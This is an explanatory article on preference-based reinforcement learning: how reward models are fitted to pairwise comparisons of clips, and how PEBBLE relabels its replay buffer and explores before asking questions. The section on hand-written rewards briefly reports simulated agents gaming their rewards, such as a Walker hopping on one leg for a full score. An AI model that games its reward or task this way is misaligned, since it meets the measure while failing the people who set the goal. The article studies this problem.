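# Reward learning in preference-based reinforcement learning: PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and the choice of which comparisons to ask for

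## How an agent learns from comparisons instead of a reward function

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as the controller of a simulated robot, without a hand-written measure of success. A teacher, who may be a person or a program, looks at pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip of each pair. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to score each moment of behaviour, and the agent learns to maximise its total score. People answer slowly and cost money, so much of the research aims to train a competent agent with fewer answers. PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE share this aim, and each changes parts of the training loop from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

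### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, takes an *action*, and receives from its environment a new state and a *reward*, a single number that rates the step. For example, in Walker, a standard test in this field, the agent controls a simulated two-legged figure that moves in a vertical plane. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), the state is 24 numbers for the positions and velocities of the figure's joints, and the action is six numbers.

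The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing: a state goes in, and an action (or a probability for each possible action) comes out. The *return* is the total reward from some step $t$ onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

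The reward for a single step is a poor guide to whether the action was good. A Walker that throws itself forward can gain speed on that step and fall ten steps later. Agents therefore use a *value function* to estimate long-term return. $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from starting in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$, and $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. An agent with a good estimate of $Q$ can improve by favouring actions with higher $Q$, so many current algorithms train two networks together, an "actor" for the policy and a "critic" for $Q$.

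Algorithms also differ in whether they reuse old experience. An *on-policy* algorithm trains only on steps that the agent has just taken. An *off-policy* algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on them repeatedly, including steps from much earlier, less skilled versions of the agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training learns more from the same data. Each stored step includes the reward that the agent received at the time. These rewards remain valid if the reward function is fixed, but in preference-based learning every batch of answers changes the reward model, so the stored rewards become outdated. Much of PEBBLE's design addresses this problem.

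### What goes wrong with hand-written rewards

A reward function must increase with what people want, and it must do so often enough for an untrained agent to learn from it. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) likewise lists both the resulting behaviour and the progress of learning as concerns for the designer. A reward given only for success matches the goal, but an agent that never succeeds by chance learns nothing from it. Designers therefore also reward things that usually accompany success, and the agent may find a way to earn those rewards without succeeding.

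An agent can maximize a hand-written reward without behaving as its designer intended. In the standard walking task for the simulated Walker, the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1 and depends on torso height and forward speed (*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2021). In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a Walker on the hand-written reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, because the reward doesn't depend on which legs the Walker uses. When they replaced the reward with 200 comparisons from a human teacher, the Walker learned to use both legs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such exploits, includes a simulated humanoid that walks without using its feet.

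Adding a reward term for using both legs would probably work for Walker. But the designer finds out that the term is missing only by watching the agent hobble, and a person who has to watch anyway might as well judge the behavior directly. On physical robots, measuring what the reward depends on can also require extra sensors. Lee and colleagues mention accelerometers to detect that a door has opened and thermal cameras to follow pouring.

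### The training loop of 2017

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, removed the reward function from the agent's view and put three processes in its place.

1. The agent acts. Its policy runs in the environment and produces long stretches of behaviour. The reward model gives each step a number, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total.
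2. The system cuts segments out of this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them in pairs to the teacher. One such pair is a *query*. The teacher answers that the left clip is better, that the right one is, that they tie, or that no comparison is possible. The system discards queries of the last sort and stores the other answers as *labels*.
3. The reward model learns from the labels. Training adjusts it until the clip that the teacher preferred tends to have the higher total of learned reward. (The formula, and the reason for training several reward models at once, belong to the next section.)

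All three processes run at the same time. The first sends the agent's behaviour to the second, the second sends labels to the third, and the third sends updated reward models back to the first, so the agent doesn't have to wait while a person compares clips. The contractors who did most of the labelling had a short description of each task and took three to five seconds on an average query. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were instructed to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moves further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker, and to judge only what they saw in the clip.

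The team also removed clues about the goal that didn't come from the comparisons. In the usual version of the robotics tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, so the agent can learn something about the goal even if it never sees a reward. The team replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about like the rest of the reward. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score.

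Labels have to be collected throughout training because the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels before training, the results were poor. An untrained agent shows only a beginner's behaviour, so the reward model learns only part of the task from those labels, and the agent then pursues that part to extremes. In Pong, agents trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same rally over and over. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from the untrained policy at the start, and the rate of new comparisons fell as training went on.

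The reward keeps shifting, so the team chose on-policy algorithms (TRPO for the robots, A2C for the games), which can cope with the changes but need a great deal of fresh experience.

### What the loop achieved

The first tests used eight simulated robotics tasks whose true reward was hidden from the agent. With 700 labels from people, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also tested a *scripted teacher*, a program that compares two clips by their true reward and always picks the higher. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The human results come from a single run per task, and an author did the labelling for two of the eight tasks.

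With 1,400 labels from the scripted teacher, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the teacher's answers are based only on that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) suggests that the learned reward may be better shaped because it gives credit to behaviour that usually leads to high reward. One of the paper's NIPS reviewers found the result highly unexpected and the explanation unsatisfying. The doubt seems fair. Each curve averages five runs, and training on the learned reward was less stable, so the slight lead may be due to chance.

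Learning from comparisons was harder on Atari, where results varied across seven games with 5,500 human labels each. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels outperformed the one trained on the true reward, because the human teachers gave credit for any progress towards passing another car, and an agent exploring at random rarely passes one. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. With a scripted teacher, the agent came close to the results of training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong after only 3,300 labels, but never matched them in Space Invaders or Breakout.

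The most quoted result comes from tasks with no true reward to compare with. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 queries answered in less than an hour. The Half-Cheetah robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. Writing a reward function for either behaviour seems hard. However, the authors did the labelling themselves and knew well what they were looking for.

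Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that one Atari run cost about \$25 in computing and that 5,000 labels cost about \$36 in labour at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. Four years later, Lee and colleagues still saw a large burden on the human, which they attributed to the amount of experience that on-policy algorithms need. The 2017 estimate holds for a single successful run on a task that anyone can judge after five minutes' practice. It seems less convincing when a task needs expert judges or when developers must repeat the run to get it right.

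### Earlier work

Earlier work had used versions of this loop, and Christiano and colleagues presented their own contribution as one of scale. Kaufmann and colleagues trace preference-based reinforcement learning to two groups who arrived at it independently in 2011. One was Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, whose *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) dealt with swarm robotics, where simulators are poor and nobody can say what an individual robot ought to do. Their robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is and build the next candidate. They wanted this to work with between a few dozen and a couple of hundred rankings. Their next paper, *APRIL* (2012), added a rule for choosing which policy to demonstrate next. It needed about 15 demonstrations on two small problems, driving an underpowered car up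 a hill and dosing a simulated cancer patient, with a program acting as the expert. The other 2011 group compared actions available in a given state instead of whole performances, and *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) started from the observation that in many domains numerical rewards are missing or arbitrary. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) came closest to the later loop. It showed a simulated expert pairs of short clips that started from the same state, on four small control problems. On the hill-climbing car, 50 carefully chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones. The 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues added deep networks for both policy and reward, real people as teachers, and clips that need not share a starting state. Short clips made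 the larger scale practical. By their own comparison with Akrour's experiments, Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. Two of the three NIPS reviewers thought this a modest advance in method, which was correct, but the main contribution was scale.

### Two kinds of efficiency, and where to test them

The number of queries that a method may ask in training is its *feedback budget*. *Feedback efficiency* is how well the agent performs for a given number of queries, and *sample efficiency* is how well it performs for a given number of steps in the environment. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this field, measure the first by varying the budget and computing

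$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the preference-based agent}}{\text{average return of an agent trained on the true reward}}$$

so that 1 means the agent lost nothing by never seeing the reward. The two efficiencies can come apart. An agent whose teacher judged every second of its behaviour might learn in few steps and still exhaust the teacher. But they tend to move together, because an agent that learns slowly passes through more intermediate stages, and the reward model needs labels for those stages too.

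Nearly all comparisons between methods use two collections of simulated tasks. The DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl) has bodies such as Walker, Cheetah and the four-legged Quadruped, with tasks such as standing, walking and running. Researchers score an agent by its return under the suite's own reward. Meta-World has manipulation tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or sweeping an object into a target. Researchers usually score these by success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the task.

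Each suite has its own reward, so a scripted teacher can answer thousands of queries for free, and most published results use one. Recent work still does this. For example, *PRIMT* (2025) uses large pre-trained models as a source of feedback, but it also uses Walker and Hopper tasks and a scripted teacher that compares total rewards.

A designer can reduce the number of labels needed in four ways. The first is to reuse experience, since an agent that keeps learning from its replay buffer needs fewer new steps and so fewer rounds of questions. The second is to choose queries that will improve the reward model, rather than ones whose answers it already predicts correctly. The third is to use the unlabelled clips, which make up most of the agent's behaviour and which the reward model can sometimes label itself. The fourth is to encourage exploration, because a teacher can only judge what the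 agent has done, and there is nothing useful to compare if the agent never tries anything new.

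## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

A teacher chooses between two clips, but the agent needs a reward for every step. Inferring rewards from these choices requires an assumption about how teachers choose. The 2017 loop uses the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons, and so do PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE.

### The preference predictor and its loss

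Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward model's output at one step, and $\hat R(\sigma)=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$ for its total over a segment $\sigma$. The *preference predictor* turns two totals into the probability that the teacher prefers the first segment:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}+e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2))}}$$

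The probability that the teacher prefers one clip depends only on the gap between the two clips' totals. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives 0.993. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The sum has no discount factor, so the formula treats the teacher as indifferent to when something happens in the clip.

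Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded answers probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single label is

$$\text{loss} = -\mu_1 \log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - (1-\mu_1) \log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

where $\mu_1$ is 1 if the teacher preferred the first segment, 0 if the teacher preferred the second, and ½ for a tie.

Suppose the reward model gives the first clip a total of 1.2 and the second a total of 0.5. The gap is 0.7, so the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first is about 0.67. If the teacher does prefer it, the loss is $-\log 0.67$, or about 0.40. If the teacher prefers the second, the loss is about 1.10. The derivative shows what training does next. For any step $t$ of the first clip, when the teacher preferred that clip,

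$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)} = \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu_1 \approx 0.67 - 1 = -0.33$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so training, which moves against the gradient, pushes the reward of every step in the preferred clip up with a strength of 0.33 and the reward of every step in the other clip down with the same strength.

### One answer, fifty steps

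Suppose both clips are 50 steps long and the teacher preferred the first because the Walker in the second stumbled at step 31. The stumble and the 49 ordinary steps around it each get the same downward push of 0.33. A reward gap of 0.014 at every step fits the answer as well as a gap of 0.7 at step 31 and none elsewhere, because both give the same predicted probability and therefore the same loss. A preference between whole clips therefore doesn't reveal which step caused it, which is the *credit assignment* problem.

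More labels help because the reward model has to give similar rewards to similar steps. Ordinary strides appear in both winning and losing clips, so the updates that raise and lower their rewards roughly cancel. Stumbles appear mostly in losing clips, so training lowers their rewards. With few labels, the updates for ordinary strides cancel poorly. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that many reward functions then fit all the answers, and training arrives at one of them more or less arbitrarily. That function may rank the labelled clips correctly and still mislead the agent in states that no labelled clip contained.

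*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) plots the learned rewards within single clips of a Meta-World task in which the arm closes a box. A standard reward model's curve was almost flat, while the true reward rose and fell. On another task, unplugging a peg, more than 40 per cent of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the standard model's predictions for most steps were near the middle of the range, around 0.4 to 0.5. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which they say stops separating two clips once the preferred one has the higher total. That seems overstated, because in the worked example the preferred clip already leads by 0.7 and still gets a push of 0.33, which falls to 0.05 only at a lead of 3. It looks more likely that the rewards are flat because the push is spread evenly across the clip.

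### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step raises the total for each 50-step clip by $50c$. The gap between any two clips stays the same, and so does every predicted answer, so comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the zero point of the reward. The zero point may still affect the agent's behavior if an episode can end early, because a bonus for every step teaches the agent to keep the episode going and a penalty teaches it to finish quickly. Christiano and colleagues had already removed early endings from their tasks, so the constant added the same amount to every episode.

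Doubling every reward changes the predictions. The gap of 0.7 becomes 1.4, and the probability rises from 0.67 to 0.80. Labels from a teacher who is sometimes inconsistent therefore help determine the scale of the rewards. Labels from a scripted teacher that always picks the higher total constrain it much less, because once the model ranks all the labelled pairs correctly, larger rewards always lower the loss. The scale matters because reinforcement learning algorithms have settings, such as the learning rate, that suit rewards of a certain size.

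Christiano and colleagues dealt with both problems after fitting, by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the Atari games. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), who introduced RUNE in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead built a limit into the network because several reward functions can fit the same answers. The network's last operation is a tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a 50-step clip can never total more than 50. This stops the rewards from growing without limit, but their zero point can still drift within the range.

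### Training several reward models at once

Both groups fit an *ensemble* of three reward models and average their outputs to get the reward for the agent. The models need to differ because later methods use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty when picking queries and guiding exploration.

Christiano and colleagues trained each of the three models on a different random sample of the labels. With 700 labels, each model was trained on 700 draws with replacement, so some labels appeared several times and others never. They also held out a fraction $1/e$ of the labels (about 37 per cent) for each model, the same share that such a draw misses on average. To detect and limit memorisation, they adjusted a penalty on large network weights to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They normalised each model's output separately before averaging,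 since the models' zero points and scales need not match.

Liang and colleagues gave all three models the same labels. Each network starts from different random weights, is trained on the labels in different random batches, and minimises its own loss. This makes full use of a small set of labels, but the models differ only through chance in training. Resampling is still in use. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from fixed datasets, trains its reward models by resampling and keeps the Bradley-Terry predictor.

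It is hard to tell from the 2017 experiments how much the ensemble itself helps. When Christiano and colleagues trained a single model instead, they also had to choose queries at random, because measuring disagreement requires more than one model.

### Allowing for random answers

According to the plain formula, a teacher almost never picks the worse clip when the gap is large. People do, through inattention or a slip on the keyboard, and their error rate doesn't fall to zero however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the teacher answers at random 10 per cent of the time:

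$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

In the worked example this lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. The effect is much larger when the model strongly favors one clip and the teacher picks the other. Suppose the model has one clip ahead by 10 and the teacher picks the other. Under the plain formula the loss is about 10, and the push on every step is close to 1, the largest it can be. Under the adjusted formula the loss can't exceed 3.0, and the push falls below 0.001, so the answer is in effect treated as a mistake. The adjustment is a fixed guess about teachers in general. It doesn't identify which answers are wrong, which is a separate problem with its own methods.

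### How long a clip should be, and why not ask for scores

Longer clips give the teacher more to judge but make the credit problem worse. On their simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues tried comparing single steps instead of 1.5-second clips (15 to 60 steps, depending on the robot). With 700 labels from the scripted teacher, performance differed greatly, and they judged that single steps would need significantly more comparisons to do as well. Longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame.

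The team chose the clip length based on how long people took to answer. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time to answer grew in proportion to the length of the clip. The team aimed for the shortest length at which this was true, which for Atari was 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derive a similar trade-off for a method that trains the policy straight from comparisons, with no reward model. They also change the assumption about the teacher. In their formula, the teacher adds up the rewards in the clip and then adds an estimate of how well the agent will do from the last step onwards. Imagine two clips of a robot at the same average distance from a goal, one approaching and the other moving away. If the reward is closeness to the goal, the plain sum makes them a tie,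 but any person would prefer the first. If the teacher watches $N$ steps in all, cut into clips of $L$ steps, then with probability $1-\delta$ the error in estimating the policy's value is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

where $\nu$ is the largest mistake the teacher can make about the future. The first term grows with $L$, because longer clips mean fewer answers. The second shrinks, because the teacher sees more and has to guess less. On the simulated Half-Cheetah, with lengths from 5 to 40 steps and six different budgets, the best length rose with the budget, as the formula predicts. The test is a long way from human teaching, since the program that stood in for the teacher answered each comparison 50 times so that the method could estimate a probability.

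Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to numerical scores mainly because people gave them more consistently. They also tested the choice without people, by training the reward model to predict the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this did much worse than comparisons, even though a true total contains all the information in a comparison. They suggest that the size of the rewards varied too much for the model to predict well. On Atari, where they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, the two approaches gave quite different results from game to game, and neither was consistently better.

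### Predictors that weigh the steps

The plain sum rests on two assumptions: that the reward for a step depends only on that step's state and action, and that every step counts equally in the teacher's judgement. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, drop both. Their predictor has the same exponential form but replaces each total with a weighted sum:

$$\hat R(\sigma) = \sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

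Here $\hat r_t$ depends on everything in the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, computes both. At each step it summarizes the clip so far, and a second layer turns these summaries into rewards and weights. The weights sum to one, so the model can put most of the weight on a single decisive moment. The weights are used only to fit the reward, and the agent receives only $\hat r_t$ when it trains.

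Kim and colleagues tested this with agents that learned from recorded behaviour without taking any new steps. They answered the queries themselves, 100 to 1,000 per dataset, on clips of 100 steps. The baseline was a standard network that computes each step's reward from that step alone. The table gives average scores over eight runs per dataset. For the mazes and locomotion, 100 is an expert's score, and manipulation scores are success rates in per cent.

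| Tasks | True reward | Per-step model, human labels | Preference Transformer, human labels | Per-step model, scripted teacher | Preference Transformer, scripted teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 49.4 | 26.3 | 50.0 |
| Locomotion | 84.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot-arm manipulation | 78.6 | 72.8 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 77.6 |

The clear gain is in the mazes. It can't come only from a better model of human judgement, because it also appears with the scripted teacher, which does add up equally weighted step rewards. Kim and colleagues think the history in the input helps produce a better-shaped reward. In locomotion the advantage appears only with human labels, and nearly all of it comes from the two Hopper datasets, where the per-step model's scores varied by 24 to 30 points between runs. On the two Walker datasets the methods are level.

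The best evidence in Preference Transformer for a reward with memory is the Hopper's double backflip. A single state doesn't show whether the robot is in its first rotation or its second, so a per-step reward can't specify exactly two. With 300 human queries, the agent trained with Preference Transformer's reward learned the double backflip, and the agent trained with a per-step reward model did not.

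The gains didn't carry over when Gao and colleagues ran both models on eight Meta-World tasks. They chose Meta-World because earlier work had found that agents can score well on the locomotion and maze datasets even with wrong rewards. Preference Transformer had a lower success rate than the per-step model on seven of the eight tasks with 100 labels, and on six with 200. Gao and colleagues suspect that it is too complex for some of the tasks. A shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, since Kim and colleagues used only 100 queries on the smaller mazes. Following a long route through a maze may depend more on memory than opening a drawer does.

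Gao and colleagues kept the per-step model but took the weights from one recorded expert demonstration. They measured how far each step of a labelled clip lay from the nearest expert step and gave the closest steps the most weight. Averaged over the eight tasks with 200 labels, the success rate was 69 per cent, against 42 for the plain per-step model and 39 for Preference Transformer. With 200 labels from people, their method reached 56 per cent on closing a box and 70 on sweeping an object into a target, where Preference Transformer reached 19 and 39. The comparison is uneven because the other two methods don't use a demonstration, but recording one takes little effort if somebody can perform the task.

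Verma and Metcalf take the weights from the agent's own experience. They train a second transformer to predict the next state and measure its attention to each earlier step. An additional loss then pulls the reward model's output for each step towards that step's share of the attention, multiplied by the clip's predicted total. They report 20 per cent more reward on Meta-World and 15 per cent more on DMControl than the baselines, which included PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE. The method assumes that the steps that help to predict the future are also the ones a person watches. Gao and colleagues tried this kind of additional loss with their own demonstration-based weights, and on all three tasks they tested it did worse than putting the weights directly into the sum. They think the two losses conflict.

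Most recently, *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted a reward model to labels from up to 100 crowdsourced annotators, who don't all look for the same things. The model contains four expert sub-models and a small network that weights them based on the whole clip. With a single expert it reduces to PrefMMT, an earlier transformer that processes states and actions separately before combining them. On locomotion datasets the per-step model scored 60.7, PrefMMT 77.4 and PrefMoE 84.3. When the same number of labels came from only ten annotators, the gap between PrefMMT and PrefMoE nearly vanished, which supports the idea that the experts help with disagreement between people. On Meta-World, where ten annotators did all the labelling, PrefMMT averaged 73.4 per cent success and PrefMoE 74.6, against 62.7 for the per-step model. The per-step model did as well as either transformer only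 on closing a window, which is a short and predictable movement.

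## PEBBLE: reusing old experience and exploring before the first question

The 2017 loop used on-policy algorithms because its reward kept changing. PEBBLE uses an off-policy algorithm, with two additions to make it work with a learned reward. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recomputes every reward in the replay buffer. Before the teacher answers any questions, the agent also explores briefly on its own, so that the first clips are worth comparing.

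### Why stored rewards go out of date

PEBBLE's learner is soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm from 2018. Each entry in its buffer holds a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. From an entry SAC computes a target for the critic,

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar V(s')$$

and adjusts the critic to bring $Q(s,a)$ closer to $y$. The term $\bar V(s')$ is the critic's own estimate of what the next state is worth, plus a small bonus that keeps the policy's choices varied. SAC then shifts the actor towards actions with a high $Q$.

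Only the reward in a replay buffer entry goes out of date. Suppose the Walker lunged forward when the reward model had seen few labels and gave the lunge a reward of 0.6. Later labels show that lunges end in falls, and after training on them the model gives the same step −0.2. With a discount of 0.99 and a next state worth 5, the stored reward gives a target of $0.6 + 4.95 = 5.55$, while the current reward gives $-0.2 + 4.95 = 4.75$. If the critic trains on the old reward, it overrates the lunge by 0.8, and the actor keeps lunging.

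Errors in the reward accumulate over steps, because the same critic also estimates the value of the next state. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable labels, shows that if the reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at every step, the critic can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is a hundred times $\varepsilon$ at a discount of 0.99. A reward that is 0.8 too high throughout a stretch of behaviour could therefore inflate the estimate by as much as 80.

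The way the buffer fills makes this worse. The agent mostly does what the current reward model scores highly, so the buffer collects the most copies of behaviours that an early model overrated. It also holds near-identical steps with contradictory rewards, some stored before a reward model update and some after.

On-policy learners have much less of this trouble. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues built PrefPPO, a version of the 2017 method that uses a newer on-policy algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). On Walker, it runs 32 copies of the environment for 500 steps each, trains on those 16,000 steps, and then discards them, so every reward it uses comes from a recent model.

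### Relabelling the buffer

After each update of the reward model, PEBBLE uses the new model to recompute the reward for every stored state and action and replace the old rewards. In the example, this lowers the target from 5.55 to 4.75. The agent takes no new steps, and the rest of the buffer stays the same.

This also makes old experience more useful. A step from the first minutes of training, when the reward model had been trained on almost no labels, now has a reward based on every answer the teacher has given, so the agent can learn more from it than it could at the time.

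*Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review, calls the heavy computation needed for relabelling the main limitation of this approach. The settings in *B-Pref* suggest that this computation is modest for small networks. On the Meta-World tasks, with 20,000 queries in sessions of 100 and a session every 5,000 steps, the reward model changes 200 times over about a million steps. The buffer grows by 5,000 steps between sessions, so relabelling recomputes roughly 100 million rewards in total. If SAC makes one update per step, with 512 stored steps in each, it processes 512 million, and those also need backward passes through the actor and critic. The computation for relabelling would matter more if the reward model worked from images, since each stored frame would have to go through a much larger network.

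*Meta-Reward-Net* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) instead recomputes rewards only when SAC draws them from the buffer. In the Meta-World example, this would mean computing 512 million rewards instead of 100 million, so it saves computation only when the reward model changes much more often than once every 5,000 steps. It does in *Meta-Reward-Net*, which also adjusts the reward model between feedback sessions.

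### Exploring before the first question

An untrained policy picks its actions more or less at random. A Walker with such a policy falls over and twitches on the ground, and a human teacher comparing two clips of this has no useful basis for preferring either. A scripted teacher that always picks the clip with the higher total reward will still answer, but its label records a difference that hardly matters. The first labels are therefore nearly worthless, even though the whole run builds on them. Ibarz and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by starting from demonstrations of the task, but Lee and colleagues point out that suitable demonstrations are often too expensive to obtain.

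PEBBLE trains the agent to behave in varied ways before it asks anything. The measure of variety is the *state entropy*,

$$\mathcal{H}(s) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(s)]$$

where $p(s)$ is the density of the agent's visits around state $s$. Entropy is low if the agent keeps returning to a few states and high if its visits are spread widely. The agent can't measure $p$ by counting, because in 24 dimensions it almost never visits exactly the same state twice. It can estimate the density from distances instead. Suppose the $k$-th nearest of $N$ visited states lies at distance $\rho$ from $s$. A ball of radius $\rho$ around $s$ then contains about $k$ of the $N$ states, and its volume is $c\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $c$ is a constant. So

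$$p(s) \approx \frac{k}{N c \rho^d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log p(s) \approx d\log\rho + \log\frac{Nc}{k}$$

The last term is the same for every state, and $d$ is fixed. To raise the entropy, the agent only needs to raise the average of $\log\rho$. PEBBLE therefore gives it that quantity as a reward during this phase:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

where $s^k$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among the visited states. This is an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus that the agent computes for itself with no teacher. A state whose $k$-th neighbour is at distance 0.1 earns −2.3, one at distance 1 earns 0, and one at distance 2 earns 0.69. Because of the logarithm, doubling the distance is always worth 0.69, so the agent gains as much by spreading out a little in a crowded region as by going twice as far in an empty one. The bonus also shrinks as a region fills up. An agent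 that discovers one odd pose earns less each time it returns to it and has to find something else.

The exploration phase lasts 10,000 steps, which on Walker is half the interval between two feedback sessions. By the end, the agent can't do the task, but it moves in many different ways, and a teacher can reasonably prefer staggering upright to rolling on the ground.

The weakness of this reward is that it does not depend on the task. Distance weights all state coordinates equally, including Walker's joint velocities, so kicking fast while lying down can earn as much as getting up. A robot arm can earn reward for novelty by waving in empty space without touching the drawer it is supposed to open, and the teacher then has to compare two ways of waving. The benchmark tasks hide part of the problem because their true rewards are dense, so a scripted teacher can still prefer the wave that passed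 closer to the drawer.

*SENIOR* (2025) starts with the same kind of undirected exploration as PEBBLE, but once labels arrive it estimates which states appear most often in the preferred clips and steers the agent's exploration towards them. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), which gets its comparisons from a language model, first trains the agent on an arbitrary stand-in reward and fits the first reward model to clips from that phase. This should produce more purposeful behaviour than a search for novelty, but the first clips depend on which stand-in someone picked.

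### The whole algorithm

The settings below are those that Lee and colleagues published for PEBBLE in *B-Pref*.

1. **Start.** The system creates an actor, a critic and three reward models with random weights, together with an empty replay buffer and an empty set of labels. Each reward model has three layers of 256 units and an output between −1 and 1.
2. **Explore.** For 10,000 steps the agent acts, receives the novelty reward $r^{\text{int}}$ and trains with SAC. Every step goes into the buffer.
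3. **Ask.** The system cuts pairs of segments from the buffer, 50 steps long in DMControl and 25 in Meta-World, and the teacher compares them. The answers join the set of labels.
4. **Fit.** The three reward models train on all the labels so far, with the cross-entropy loss of the previous section.
5. **Relabel.** The system recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer. The first time round, this replaces all the novelty rewards.
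6. **Act and learn.** At each step the agent acts, the reward model scores the step, and the result goes into the buffer. SAC draws a random batch from the buffer (1,024 steps in DMControl, 512 in Meta-World) and updates the critic and the actor.
7. **Repeat.** After 20,000 steps on Walker, 30,000 on Quadruped or 5,000 on Meta-World, the loop returns to step 3, until the feedback budget is used up. From then on only step 6 continues.

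On the locomotion tasks, PEBBLE spreads its query budget over ten sessions, for example 1,000 queries in sessions of 100. The reward model stops changing after the tenth session, and the rest of the run is ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed reward. Meta-World runs use 200 sessions, so relabelling happens many more times.

Researchers have kept PEBBLE's basic design while replacing other parts. *PRIMT* uses PEBBLE as the base for every method it compares. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) uses PEBBLE's SAC implementation even for agents that learn from ratings. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* relabels the whole buffer as PEBBLE does, but uses a different off-policy algorithm, DQN.

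### Results with a scripted teacher

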